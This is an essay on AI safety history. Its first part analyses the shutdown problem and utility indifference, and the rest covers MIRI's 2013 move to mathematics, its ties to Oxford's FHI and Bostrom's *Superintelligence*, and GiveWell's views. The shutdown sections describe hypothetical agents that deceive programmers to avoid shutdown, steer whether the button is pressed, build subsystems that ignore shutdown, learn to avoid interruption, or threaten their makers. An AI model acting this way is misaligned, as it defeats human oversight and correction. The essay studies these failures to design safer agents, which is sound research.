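In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues wanted an AI that would tolerate or help with attempts to correct it, would not deceive its programmers, would repair broken safety measures or report them, and would build the same behaviour into any AI it created. They rejected penalising an AI for deception, because an AI that gained from misleading people would search for ways to do so that the penalty did not cover. They thought it unwise to run such a search even if they expected it to fail. They preferred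 to remove the incentive to deceive rather than add a penalty to counteract it.

They studied a small part of the subject, which they called the shutdown problem. An agent takes one action, observes whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then takes another action. The programmers have two utility functions, *N* for normal operation and *S* for shutdown. They don't fully trust *N*, which is why they want the button. The problem is to combine the two functions so that the agent meets five requirements:

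1. It shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause anyone else to press it.
4. Any new agents or subsystems it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises *N*.

The obvious solution, using *N* when nobody has pressed the button and *S* when somebody has, can give the agent a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose normal operation is worth 100 and shutdown is worth 50, and the programmers are equally likely to press the button or leave it alone. The agent expects 75. If it could deceive them into never pressing the button, at a loss of 1, it would expect 99, so it has reason to deceive them. If shutdown were worth 200, it would have reason to get them to press the button, and might deliberately do harm so that they would. Making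 shutdown worth exactly 100 removes both incentives, but only until circumstances change. If the agent won a lottery, for example, normal operation would again be worth more than shutdown.

Armstrong's compensation adjusts to such changes. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent maximises *N* if nobody presses the button and *S* + *f*(*a*) if somebody does, where *a* is its first action and:

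*f*(*a*) = E(*N* | not pressed; *a*) − E(*S* | pressed; *a*)

The first term makes up for the normal utility the agent loses by shutting down, and the second cancels the utility it expects from *S*. The expected value of an action is therefore E(*N* | not pressed; *a*), whether or not anyone presses the button. The agent will not give up any normal utility to change the chance that somebody presses the button. If somebody does press it, the agent maximises *S* and shuts down, because *f*(*a*) no longer depends on anything it can do.

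### Where indifference falls short

This agent shuts down on command, but it has no reason to make sure that the things it builds do too. Soares and colleagues gave the example of an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that software which responds to the button takes slightly more effort to write. If the programmers press the button, machinery that ignores it could cause a serious accident:

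| | Software obeys the button | Software ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| Value if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| Value of shutdown before compensation | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation | +99 | +1,100 |
| Value of shutdown after compensation | 99 | 100 |

The agent chooses the software that ignores the button because the formula fully compensates it for the accident. It would make the same choice if the accident were a million times worse. Although an indifferent AI has no reason to make its successors care about the button, it also has no reason to make them obey it. The agent's choice breaks the requirement about new agents and subsystems, and it shows that Armstrong's reply to the commenter was wrong.

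The agent can also gain by arranging for the button to be pressed. It evaluates each action as though the button will not be pressed, so it can "manage the news" by linking the button to bad luck. Suppose it receives 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so it expects 10. The arm does not affect the coin, but it makes the agent shut down half the time.

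The same reasoning can lead the agent to *prevent* people from pressing the button. If an arm already presses the button after heads, the agent expects 0, because an unpressed button now means tails. Removing the arm raises that expectation to 5. Programmers could play the same role as the arm. If they would shut the agent down after an event that it considers very good news, the agent would have reason to change their minds. The method therefore breaks requirements 2 and 3 in general, although it blocks the simpler kinds of manipulation. The agent does maximise *N* until somebody presses the button, but in a distorted way, because it acts as if nobody ever will.

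Much of this second problem comes from a change the joint paper made to Armstrong's method. Armstrong had compared a signal that gets through with one that a random event blocks, whereas the joint paper compared a pressed button with an unpressed one. In his version, the agent gains nothing by building the arm. When the arm presses the button after tails, the agent's compensation is what it would have received if the wire had blocked the signal, which is still nothing, so it expects 5 either way. A commenter on *AI indifference through utility manipulation* had made a similar objection, about an AI that kills itself whenever it loses a lottery, and withdrew it after Armstrong explained this point.

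Armstrong's version has a different weakness, which Soares and colleagues mentioned briefly. It avoids giving the agent a false belief, but the agent still acts in some ways as if it had one, so it takes bad gambles. For example, it might get somebody to press the button and then bet its whole fortune, at poor odds, that the wire will block the signal, which almost certainly won't happen.

Soares and colleagues also wrote that Armstrong's version solves the problem of the machinery. This appears to be a mistake, since the same compensation cancels the loss from the accident in his version too. Armstrong listed the problem in his 2015 paper and said a small change might resolve it. He added that an indifferent agent will sacrifice anything it may value in future for a tiny gain now, and called this "a feature of the setup, not a bug".

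Two difficulties would remain even with a better formula. One is deciding how many resources an agent should devote to keeping its subsystems obedient. With no limit, it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down, much like the AI in Bostrom's example that never stops inspecting its paperclips. The other is defining shutdown. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it stopped every crane at once, but it would have to keep working for days to dismantle the building safely.

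The article *Utility indifference* on Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, calls Armstrong's 2010 report the first technical proposal for solving any part of corrigibility. A commenter there questioned whether the proposal addressed the right part. The original hope was for an AI that would accept correction because it understood that it might be wrong. Indifference produces some of the same behaviour without that understanding. Soares and colleagues shared the hope but did not know how to express it mathematically, so they worked on a problem they could state precisely.

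MIRI held workshops on the shutdown problem with a range of mathematicians, but according to its account, reproduced in the LessWrong post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, "nobody came up with a really good idea". MIRI also regretted emphasizing shutdown. The shutdown button stood for any single piece of information people might want an AI to use when revising its preferences, and a method that fails for one yes-or-no answer is unlikely to work for thousands of more complicated ones.

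### Learners that ignore interruptions

In 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, a researcher at Google DeepMind, studied an easier problem in "Safely Interruptible Agents". An operator sometimes has to interrupt a reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards which actions to take, and make it do nothing for a while. Armstrong and Orseau asked whether the program would learn to avoid these interruptions.

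The answer depends on the learning rule. For example, a warehouse robot might get a reward of 6 for sorting boxes indoors. It can also go outside, which earns nothing in itself, and then load a box for a reward of 10. On half of its trips outside, it starts to rain and an operator stops the robot before it can load anything.

- **Sarsa** judges an action partly by what the robot actually does next. Half of the trips outside end with 10 and half with 0, so going outside is worth 5. The robot learns to stay indoors, where nobody interrupts it.
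- **Q-learning** judges an action by the *best* thing the robot could do next. After going outside, the best next action is to load a box, so going outside is worth 10 however often the operator intervenes. The robot keeps going out.

Q-learning is therefore interruptible without modification. Armstrong and Orseau showed that Sarsa becomes interruptible with a small change, which makes the program update after an interruption as if it had gone on to take its best action. They obtained a similar result for a version of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power, and proved that the interrupted learners can still converge on the best behaviour under suitable conditions.

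Some journalists reported that the two had worked out how to build an off switch for any AI, but as far as Arbital's writers knew, neither had claimed this. Their learners cannot rewrite themselves, and Q-learning passes the test because it cannot represent the possibility of being interrupted. An AI with a good general understanding of the world could work out that a stopped robot loads no boxes. The result also leaves out the problem of the machinery, because these learners do not build other agents.

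### Revisions and later theory

Armstrong kept revising his method, and MIRI stayed involved. His June 2016 note, *Indifference utility functions*, grew out of a workshop with MIRI at FHI. It returned to his original comparison. The AI receives compensation only if somebody both presses the button and the change of goals goes through, and the amount depends on what the AI would have expected if somebody had pressed the button and the change had failed. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* (Armstrong, 2017) presented all the variants as compensatory rewards, each equal to the difference between two expected values.

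By the end of 2017, Armstrong had stopped treating indifference as a single technique. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong, 2017) separated three aims: making rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to influence it, making the agent act as if an event will never happen, and moving the agent smoothly from one behaviour to another. Indifference still had its main weakness, which he noted in *Learning values versus indifference*. An indifferent AI has no incentive to manipulate the process by which it learns values, but it also has no incentive to preserve that process.

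Decision theorists have since taken up the shutdown problem, and theorems from 2024 help explain why it is hard to solve. They show that agents meeting some seemingly reasonable conditions of rationality will often try to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed, even if they must sacrifice something they value, and that patience makes this worse. Suppose an agent gains 1 for every day that it operates. If it values each day at 90 per cent of the day before, running forever is worth 10 to it. At 99 per cent, it is worth 100. The more patient agent would give up to ten times as much to keep the button unpressed, yet people need patient agents for long projects.

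One response is to drop the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. A tiny bonus on one side is enough to break exact indifference, but people often lack a preference in a way that survives such a bonus. Someone who cannot choose between a career in law and one in music will usually still be unable to choose if the law firm offers another £10. An agent that was similarly unable to rank short and long periods of operation would not spend resources to change when it shut down, although it could still prefer more paperclips to fewer within a period of a given length. It is an open question whether developers can train a capable AI to have and keep such preferences.

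*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) proposes the opposite of indifference, an AI whose final goal is to be shut down. Such an AI would have no reason to protect itself, but the proposal deliberately breaks the requirement that an agent not try to cause its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent like this might do harm to make people press the shutdown button. Goldstein argues that the proposal can overcome this objection. The danger is certainly smaller if the AI can easily switch itself off, since it has no need to frighten anyone. But it would also do no useful work, so its makers would have to keep the switch out of reach until it had finished a task, and until then it would have a motive to threaten them.

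A more recent approach ranks obedience above the task, so that no gain in performance can outweigh a loss of control. The agent in the machinery example would then keep its working off switch instead of giving it up for one unit of convenience. But unless the designers specify when a subsystem is safe enough, this approach also brings back the question of how many resources an agent should devote to checking that it can still shut down.

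Even a correct design would be hard to verify after someone had tampered with it. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will stay safe forever, for much the same reason that none can decide whether one will ever stop. But the question is computable over a fixed number of steps, so inspectors could in principle certify an agent for a limited period and then examine it again.

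## Why did strategy go to Oxford and mathematics to Berkeley in 2013?

Mathematics had been MIRI's main work for over a year when its researchers wrote about corrigibility with Stuart Armstrong in 2014. For most of its history, the Singularity Institute had worked on strategy, public outreach and rationality training. In April 2013, renamed MIRI, it announced in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* that it would do less outreach and give priority to the mathematics of Friendly AI. It made this decision after dozens of hours of planning and with advice from more than 20 outsiders (MIRI 2013). It counted on FHI to do much of the work it was giving up.

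### Why MIRI chose mathematics

MIRI divided its past research into three kinds:

- **Expository research** explains ideas that specialists have already worked out but have left in conversations or scattered online posts.
- **Strategic research** was Carl Shulman's main work, and MIRI had often done it with FHI.
- **Friendly AI research** concerns the design of a self-improving AI with humane values. Some of its problems are mathematical, and others are philosophical problems that nobody can yet state precisely.

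MIRI thought explaining the basics again would add little, since it had already published several introductions and Bostrom's book was on its way. It still valued strategic research but struggled to find people it could pay to do it. Few people had both the knowledge and the analytical ability, and newcomers could not easily catch up because the specialists had written so little down. But for Friendly AI, MIRI had Yudkowsky, who it believed had done more than anyone to develop the technical side.

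It was also easier to interest academics in mathematics. A mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without caring about AI, while a reader of a strategy paper has to accept several disputed assumptions, such as the orthogonality thesis, before the argument can begin. Within hours of MIRI posting a draft of one result, the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers had read it and commented. His interest was a good sign for the mathematics, but not evidence that the result would make AI safer.

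Luke Muehlhauser gave further reasons in discussions on LessWrong. He expected to learn some things about strategy, such as how much harder it is to build a Friendly AI than AI in general, only by trying to design a Friendly AI. He also hoped that technical problems would attract exceptionally able young people who might later turn to strategy, as Paul Christiano had. Christiano came to the subject because he liked a puzzle about using cryptography to confine an AI, then spent more than 200 hours talking to Shulman.

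### The Löbian obstacle and the workshops

MIRI's main example of a mathematical problem was the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that an action serves its goal, and it designs a smarter successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. To approve the successor without checking each of its proofs in advance, the AI has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true.

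A theorem by the logician Martin Löb stands in the way. Let *T* be a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let □*S* mean "*T* proves *S*". Then:

if *T* proves (□*S* → *S*), then *T* proves *S*

A system that could prove □*S* → *S* for every statement *S* would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. The AI cannot establish in general that its own kind of reasoning is reliable, so it cannot approve a successor that reasons the same way.

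An AI can approve a successor with weaker axioms. Suppose each level of axioms is strong enough to prove that the level below is reliable. An AI at level 3 can build one at level 2, and so on down to level 0, where the AI cannot approve any successor by this method. Starting at a higher level only postpones the problem, and an AI that is supposed to keep improving itself should not have to weaken its reasoning each time.

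Four people attended MIRI's first research workshop, in November 2012, and worked on a related limit. Alfred Tarski had proved that a consistent language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence meaning "this sentence is not true", which would be true only if it were not true. The participants replaced truth with probability.

A sentence can mean "the system gives this sentence a probability below one half". If the system could determine its own probabilities exactly, giving the sentence 0.4 would make it true and require raising the probability to 1, while giving it 0.6 would make it false and require lowering the probability to 0. In the new logic, the system gives the sentence exactly 0.5 but can determine its own probabilities only to within an arbitrarily small margin of error. It therefore cannot determine whether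 the probability is slightly below one half, and no contradiction follows.

MIRI called the workshop surprisingly productive. When it published its plan, twelve people were attending the second workshop, and it expected later ones to have four to eight participants and cost about $5,000 each. At that price, MIRI could hold about 20 workshops for the yearly cost of a postdoctoral researcher at FHI, as estimated by a LessWrong commenter in 2011. MIRI preferred workshops to hiring because they were a cheap way to find out which people and formats produced results.

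A year later, MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) reported that the workshops had led to progress on many fronts and helped it recruit two new researchers, but that newcomers found it difficult to contribute. MIRI therefore planned tutorials for newcomers and research workshops mostly for people who already knew the subject. This weakens one of the arguments for mathematics, since an outsider might understand a clearly stated problem quickly, as MIRI had said in 2013, but still need a long time to help solve it.

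### How much MIRI left to FHI

FHI had recently increased its outreach on AI, and the new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge was about to do the same. MIRI thought it could not match the prestige of Oxford or Cambridge. It still planned to do some strategy work in 2013, but with only a minority of its research budget. Shulman, who was on MIRI's payroll, was to work on strategy for nearly the whole year, and Yudkowsky had already spent most of January to March on his report about the intelligence explosion.

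MIRI's publications changed more slowly than its plans. In a review of its strategic and expository work in 2013, MIRI listed eight papers, four book chapters, 23 analytical blog posts and 16 interviews with experts, though its staff had written the book chapters in 2011 and 2012. Even late in 2013, Muehlhauser said that most of MIRI's publications were about strategy.

Muehlhauser concluded from the year's work that MIRI should not take on large strategy projects. An interview took a few hours of staff time, and an in-depth post took 10 to 60 hours. He warned that finding enough new evidence for a 2:1 update on an important question, which would move someone from 50 per cent confidence to 67 per cent, might take as much work as ten doctoral theses. MIRI and FHI had a large backlog of strategic research that they had finished but never clearly explained, and writing that up would take less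 effort.

In June 2014 MIRI decided to finish a few strategy projects and leave most of the rest to FHI. It hoped for help from CSER and the new Future of Life Institute (FLI), but only "if they hire researchers". MIRI was therefore relying mainly on one small group in Oxford for strategy. For outreach it could also count on Stuart Russell, who taught at Berkeley, and the writer James Barrat.

The division of labour was never complete. In the 2013 plan, MIRI's examples of mathematical research included two papers by Daniel Dewey, who had since joined FHI. The 2014 plan described MIRI as the only place offering full-time jobs in Friendly AI research, but FHI was employing Dewey and Armstrong to work on technical AI safety.

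### How the private discussions became a book

The plan depended heavily on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. MIRI expected the book to explain the basics and to help new researchers catch up on strategy.

At FHI, a study group on artificial general intelligence discussed Bostrom's drafts as he wrote them. Sandberg says these discussions led to separate research papers. MIRI's staff spent more than 100 hours commenting on the drafts in 2013, compared with at least 15 hours on Robin Hanson's book about brain emulation. That autumn, Muehlhauser was starting a reading group on the nearly finished manuscript. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he included some workshop participants because he wanted them to think about strategy as well as mathematics.

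Muehlhauser was unsure whether the book contained any strategic insights new to insiders, although it had taken many person-years to write. He said that people in MIRI's own strategy meetings soon began discussing arguments that Yudkowsky and Shulman had known for at least five years and that he had never seen in writing. He valued the book because it would let others build on this work.

Bostrom contributed partly by putting the arguments in order. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, Ough (2025) compares the way he turns vague ideas into categories to mapmaking. *Superintelligence*, for example, separates ways of limiting what an AI can do, including confinement, from ways of shaping its goals. Miles Brundage notes in his *Superintelligence review* that most earlier writing on the long-term risks of AI had appeared in conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books.

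In the acknowledgements, Bostrom thanked Muehlhauser and Shulman for especially detailed comments. He named Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon, Benja Fallenstein and Katja Grace among the many people whose discussions had helped him, and thanked Malo Bourgon and Alex Vermeer of MIRI for help with the manuscript. He admitted that he could not document all the influences on the book. The acknowledgements therefore show that MIRI helped a good deal, but they seldom show who contributed which ideas.

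Shulman went further in a 2015 comment on *My Cause Selection* (Dickens, 2015), a donor's account of choosing between charities. He wrote that MIRI had contributed "substantially" to the book's publication. He was well placed to know, but he had worked for MIRI and was listing its achievements for a possible donor. Timelines Wiki repeats the claim with his comment as its only source. It also describes Bostrom as a research advisor to MIRI who never worked there. The advisory role is probably the undated position in Issa Rice's database.

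MIRI promised a reading guide so that more people would finish the book. In September 2014 Grace began leading a LessWrong reading group that covered one section a week. MIRI saw promoting the book as a way to recruit strategy researchers. It also planned to publish short descriptions of research projects, because graduate students kept asking what they could work on.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

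The book draws most clearly on the Singularity Institute's ideas in its discussion of what a superintelligence should value. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had left this question open in their handbook chapter, although Yudkowsky had proposed an answer, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in 2004.

Under this proposal, programmers would tell the AI to work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and to act where those wishes agree, rather than give it a list of values. The ancient Greek AI imagined in the handbook chapter might then have rejected slavery, if Greeks who knew more and had reflected longer would have. The outcome depends heavily on how the AI extrapolates people's wishes, and nobody knows how to specify that.

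Bostrom discussed CEV at length and adopted several of Yudkowsky's arguments for it, including that it leaves room for moral progress and gives rival groups less reason to fight over who writes the AI's goals. Each group believes it is right, so each can expect that people who knew more would agree with it.

He examined the difficulties, including whose wishes should count and how much agreement the AI should require. He also compared CEV with telling the AI to do what is morally right. The second approach would not depend on human wishes, but morality might demand that humanity sacrifice itself. His compromise was to have the AI choose whichever morally permissible action humanity's extrapolated volition would prefer.

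The 2013 plan gave the extrapolation of human values as an example of a problem that nobody could yet state clearly. When MIRI chose mathematics, it therefore set aside one of Yudkowsky's central questions, which Bostrom took up in Oxford.

### Wei Dai's case for more strategy

Muehlhauser had asked Wei Dai for feedback while preparing the plans for 2013, but Dai disagreed with the outcome. He argued on LessWrong later that year that research on Friendly AI might do more harm than good. Its problems overlap with those of building AI in general, so people who came to work on safety might end up making machines more capable, and their papers would attract others who cared only about the technical problems. He also asked how MIRI would get everyone to stop if it later decided the work was dangerous. He saw no apparent downside to getting more people interested in strategy.

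Muehlhauser asked whether Dai would prefer an AI with "120 points" of safety effort behind it to one with 40. Dai was not sure, because an AI with almost the right goals might be worse than one indifferent to people. A paperclip-making AI might kill everyone, but an AI that cared about conscious minds and had one value reversed might fill the world with suffering. Muehlhauser agreed that the question was serious, but thought work toward Friendly AI was the best way to find out how likely such a near miss would be.

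Dai thought it crazy that Yudkowsky and Shulman had worked out so much strategy and written down so little. Muehlhauser agreed, and said he had tried many remedies. He said that paying the two men more would not make them write faster. Paying other people to interview them and write up the notes had mostly failed, except when he did the writing himself, and he also had an organisation to run.

Dai replied that outsiders only had to improve on what was already public, not match what the insiders privately knew, and that he found this fairly easy to do in blog posts. Muehlhauser believed that Yudkowsky, Shulman or Bostrom had already thought of most of the ideas in those posts. If he was right, that supports Dai's case, because it means an outsider could work out some of the unpublished arguments without access to the private discussions.

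Dai's criticism had small effects but did not change MIRI's priorities. He pointed out that MIRI had dismissed further expository work in its plan while Muehlhauser was complaining that nobody had written up the strategy. Muehlhauser changed the plan to refer only to expository work "of the kind we can easily purchase", and those words are still in it. He also agreed to post some rough thoughts on whether making people more intelligent would help with Friendly AI.

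### The discussion of October 2013

On 27 October 2013 Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky met three critics: Holden Karnofsky, co-head of GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a Stanford biophysicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky said that the three of them often thought MIRI's strategy was bad, but that he did not really know what MIRI was doing or why.

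Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky supported the same plan for different reasons. Yudkowsky thought that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI should "just go do it". Muehlhauser had more reasons, including that FHI and other groups had taken over the strategy and community-building work that once kept MIRI busy. He had written on LessWrong that MIRI was unlikely to build most of a Friendly AI itself.

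Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the work, or that developers had to design an AI for safety from the start. He thought developers could add safety later, given more technical research. Building it in from the start would require less research but much more outreach, because someone would have to persuade the developers. If so, MIRI's belief in designing for safety from the start was a reason to do more outreach, which it was leaving to others.

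They also disagreed about testing. Yudkowsky accepted that someone who had drawn 1,000 good items from a well-mixed barrel could trust the next one. But a superintelligence would face conditions that nobody had tested, and one bad change to its own code could distort everything it did afterwards. In a summary published by MIRI (2014) and approved by all five participants, Steinhardt held that statistical methods can be very robust and that logical methods were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. This challenged the Löbian obstacle as a research priority, because the obstacle is most severe for an AI that acts only on proofs.

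Developers have since built the leading AI systems with statistical learning, as Steinhardt's side of the argument would suggest. He and Amodei also thought that a question-answering "oracle" was fairly plausible, and language models now answer questions on almost any subject. But they expected that examining an oracle's internal state would not be too hard. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth there, since researchers still understand only part of what happens inside these models. His concern about untested conditions also applies to systems that learn from data.

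The participants also disagreed about how far MIRI had to develop a problem before academics could work on it. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a plain-English description was enough, because academics know how to make a problem precise. Yudkowsky thought MIRI would have to get a problem 50 or 80 per cent solved before it could hand the problem to anyone else. The trouble newcomers had at the workshops fits his view, although MIRI may also have chosen unusually obscure problems or explained them badly.

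Karnofsky suggested that many of the hardest problems could wait until people had better AI tools to help solve them. Yudkowsky replied that there might be too little time by then, and that an AI able to help much might not be safe.

Steinhardt returned to the subject of academics in a January 2014 conversation with Muehlhauser, which MIRI (2014) summarised. He thought that MIRI's distance from other researchers in culture and communication was perhaps a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of its arguments. He would begin with badly engineered software and the growing use of autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had once drafted a piece along those lines, "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but some people had not been excited about the approach.

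### MIRI's later changes of course

By June 2014, MIRI had heard that AI researchers were beginning to ask what technical work they and their students could do. It credited outreach by FHI, CSER and FLI, and Russell's conversations at conferences. The division of labour was meant to produce this interest, though MIRI was also preparing to raise $1.7 million and had reason to present the plan as a success.

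At the end of 2020, Nate Soares wrote that the more engineering-heavy research MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". He was not judging the earlier mathematics, but in a strategy update early in 2024, MIRI said that the whole field, including its own researchers, had made little progress compared with what was needed. MIRI's 2014 description of its mathematical agenda as "highly tractable" now looks too optimistic.

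In 2023 MIRI made policy and communications its main priorities. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, and addressed policymakers and the public more than academics. This was a return to outreach, which it had mostly left to others for ten years.

The return to outreach does not prove that MIRI chose wrongly in 2013. MIRI changed course partly because the public and policymakers took the danger more seriously after the release of ChatGPT than it had expected. Ten years earlier, it would have found a much less receptive audience. There is also little sign of the harm that Dai feared, since today's leading systems draw little on the logic MIRI studied. His complaint about unwritten strategy has held up better, because MIRI and FHI left much of the strategy to a single book that took five years to appear.

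Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the new priorities. She argued that research would be the institute's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term, much as MIRI had argued in 2013. FHI closed soon afterwards, in April 2024, which made the old division of labour impossible.

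## Did the link with Oxford make the arguments academically respectable?

MIRI left most of its outreach to others in 2013 partly because it expected people to listen more readily to Oxford and Cambridge than to a nonprofit in Berkeley. The link with Oxford could have affected the Singularity Institute's arguments in three ways, and each would leave different evidence:

- Oxford made outsiders listen. The best evidence would be people who ignored an argument from Berkeley and took it seriously when an Oxford philosopher repeated it.
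- Oxford improved the arguments. Later versions should then fix mistakes or fill gaps in earlier ones, and somebody at FHI should have done the work.
- Oxford hid where the arguments came from. Readers would then credit Oxford with ideas that Berkeley had published first, and Oxford authors would have left out sources they knew.

Prestige and quality are hard to tell apart, because a clearer argument also wins more listeners.

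### The Singularity Institute's academic standing

In 2011 a commenter on LessWrong asked the Singularity Institute how it would deal with its "perceived and actual lack of rigor". The commenter said that "essentially no academics" believed the institute was doing high-quality research.

James Miller, an economist who was writing a book on the singularity, disagreed. He had read most of Yudkowsky's work and thought extremely highly of it. He also praised Carl Shulman's papers, including the one with Bostrom on evolution.

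A longer reply, evidently by Shulman, listed other academics. The philosopher David Chalmers considered the institute's decision theory a major advance but was frustrated that the institute had not done more to explain it to academic philosophers. Bostrom, Miller and Steve Omohundro had said that the institute's work helped their own. Evan Williams, a philosopher at Purdue University, had named three inspirations for his dissertation: John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*.

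The reply conceded that these people were a minority and that the institute had nobody with a PhD on its staff. The list also drew partly on Oxford, since it included Bostrom and Nick Beckstead, who joined FHI two years later.

According to a count posted on LessWrong in 2012, the Singularity Institute's research fellows and associates had five peer-reviewed publications from 2000 to 2011, and another eight published or forthcoming in 2012. The first five probably included Yudkowsky's two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, because the institute counted them as peer-reviewed. If so, two of the five had appeared in a book that Bostrom edited. The increase in 2012 owed less to Oxford, because up to four of the eight would have been chapters in *Singularity Hypotheses*, which had no Oxford editor.

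FHI's citation lead was also smaller than the totals in Kaj Sotala's *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* suggest. Apart from the paper on cognitive enhancement, FHI's highlighted articles had about one citation each, and none had more than five. The brain emulation roadmap had 15, although it was an FHI technical report that no journal had published. Affiliation with Oxford evidently did little to get most of the articles cited.

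The link with Oxford may have done more for press coverage than for academic respectability. In its plan for 2013, MIRI wrote of "elite university prestige that MIRI cannot match" and gave the example of the coverage in November 2012 of CSER, the new Cambridge centre. Journalists can hardly have been responding to the research of such a new centre, so the coverage is fairly good evidence that a university's name attracts attention. CSER's founders, who included the eminent astronomer Martin Rees, may also have attracted some of it.

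However, press coverage is a poor measure of academic respect. Shulman pointed out in a comment on Sotala's post that journalists often just wanted a quote from FHI on a fairly peripheral subject.

### GiveWell's assessments

The charity evaluator GiveWell left the fullest record of how one outsider's opinion changed. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky first encountered the Singularity Institute's arguments in 2007, through people such as Shulman and Michael Vassar, who later ran the institute. They also pointed him to an article by Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, on why reducing existential risk might be the best way to do good, but it did not persuade him.

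GiveWell (2010) accepted that AI carried enormous risks and regretted that so many people laughed off the subject, but did not consider the Singularity Institute a strong choice for donors. In February 2011 the institute told Karnofsky that Shulman and Anna Salamon were trying to publish its ideas in academia, partly to improve its prestige. When he said that few impressive people explicitly endorsed its mission, the institute named the investor Peter Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and nobody mentioned Oxford.

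The link with Oxford might not have helped. Karnofsky wanted to see patents, commercial products or publications, and he complained that the Singularity Institute's publications were in philosophy, "which is of questionable relevance in my view". An endorsement from a philosophy institute at Oxford would have done little to answer that complaint.

In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique on LessWrong. The post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique* reproduces the part about the organisation. He thought that an institute making enormous claims should have won better endorsements if it argued them well. He doubted that even Thiel and Ray Kurzweil agreed with its specific views, since they had seemed to disagree at the Summits. He also thought it published little for the size of its staff.

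Karnofsky's best-known objection was that the Singularity Institute ignored the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Google Maps is a tool in his sense because it scores possible routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive the car. An agent would also carry out the action it judged best. Karnofsky thought that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, and that this would be much safer than building an agent with supposedly Friendly goals. He gave the Oxford researchers no more benefit of the doubt, and made the same complaint about a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, which seemed to him to assume that a question-answering AI would be an agent trapped in a box.

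Luke Muehlhauser, who read a draft, replied that the complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing. His reply supports the view that the arguments needed to be presented better, regardless of who presented them.

Karnofsky later changed his mind about the risk, as he explained in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that experts had strong counterarguments but were not bothering to give them. When he skimmed *Superintelligence* before its release, he found its message "very similar" to MIRI's, though stated more clearly and carefully, so he expected AI researchers to ignore the book or attack it. Instead it won a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell agreed that giving AI the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and none that he saw from AI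 researchers used his distinction between tools and agents.

This is the best evidence that outsiders listened because of the link with Oxford, since people took Bostrom seriously after ignoring much the same message from the Singularity Institute. But Bostrom's book was also clearer, and it appeared during growing excitement about machine learning. Karnofsky also learnt more about that field and came to think that agents might be easier to build than tools.

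He had also begun to change his mind before the book came out. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. He got the impression that their colleagues had no definite reasons to dismiss the subject, but were uninterested in it or afraid of looking unserious. By June 2014 his best guess was that the lack of activity was not justified. A Future of Life Institute conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 reinforced his change of mind.

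Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. He thought that nobody had clearly put more thought into the subject than Bostrom or the relevant staff at MIRI, treating the two institutes as equals. Oxford's name may still have influenced him indirectly, by getting AI researchers to read *Superintelligence*, whose reception then impressed him. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* recommended the book but suggested two "highly informal" posts by the blogger Tim Urban for anyone who wanted something shorter, so academic standing was clearly not its only criterion.

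### Support that did not depend on Oxford

Chalmers is the strongest counterexample to the idea that the arguments needed the link with Oxford to become academically respectable. He was already famous for his work on consciousness when he published "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), which defended the possibility of an intelligence explosion and discussed how people might control one. He wrote that an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit had spurred him to think further about the subject, and he thanked Shulman and Vassar for comments.

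The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published Chalmers's article two years before Shulman and Bostrom's paper on evolution, so he had already made the subject respectable in that journal when the joint paper appeared. He had some contact with Oxford, since FHI listed him among its distinguished visitors for 2008–2010, but he credited the Summit.

The evidence from the standard AI textbook is more mixed. The third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, published in December 2009, cites Yudkowsky's view that designers of a Friendly AI should build friendliness in from the start, while recognising that their designs may be flawed and that the machine will change over time. Leading AI researchers had therefore noticed the idea more than four years before *Superintelligence*.

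Russell and Norvig's textbook cited Yudkowsky's chapter in the book that Bostrom co-edited. Norvig had already spoken at the 2007 Singularity Summit, so he did not need FHI to introduce him to the institute. The book probably helped because a published chapter was more conventional to cite than a draft on the web.

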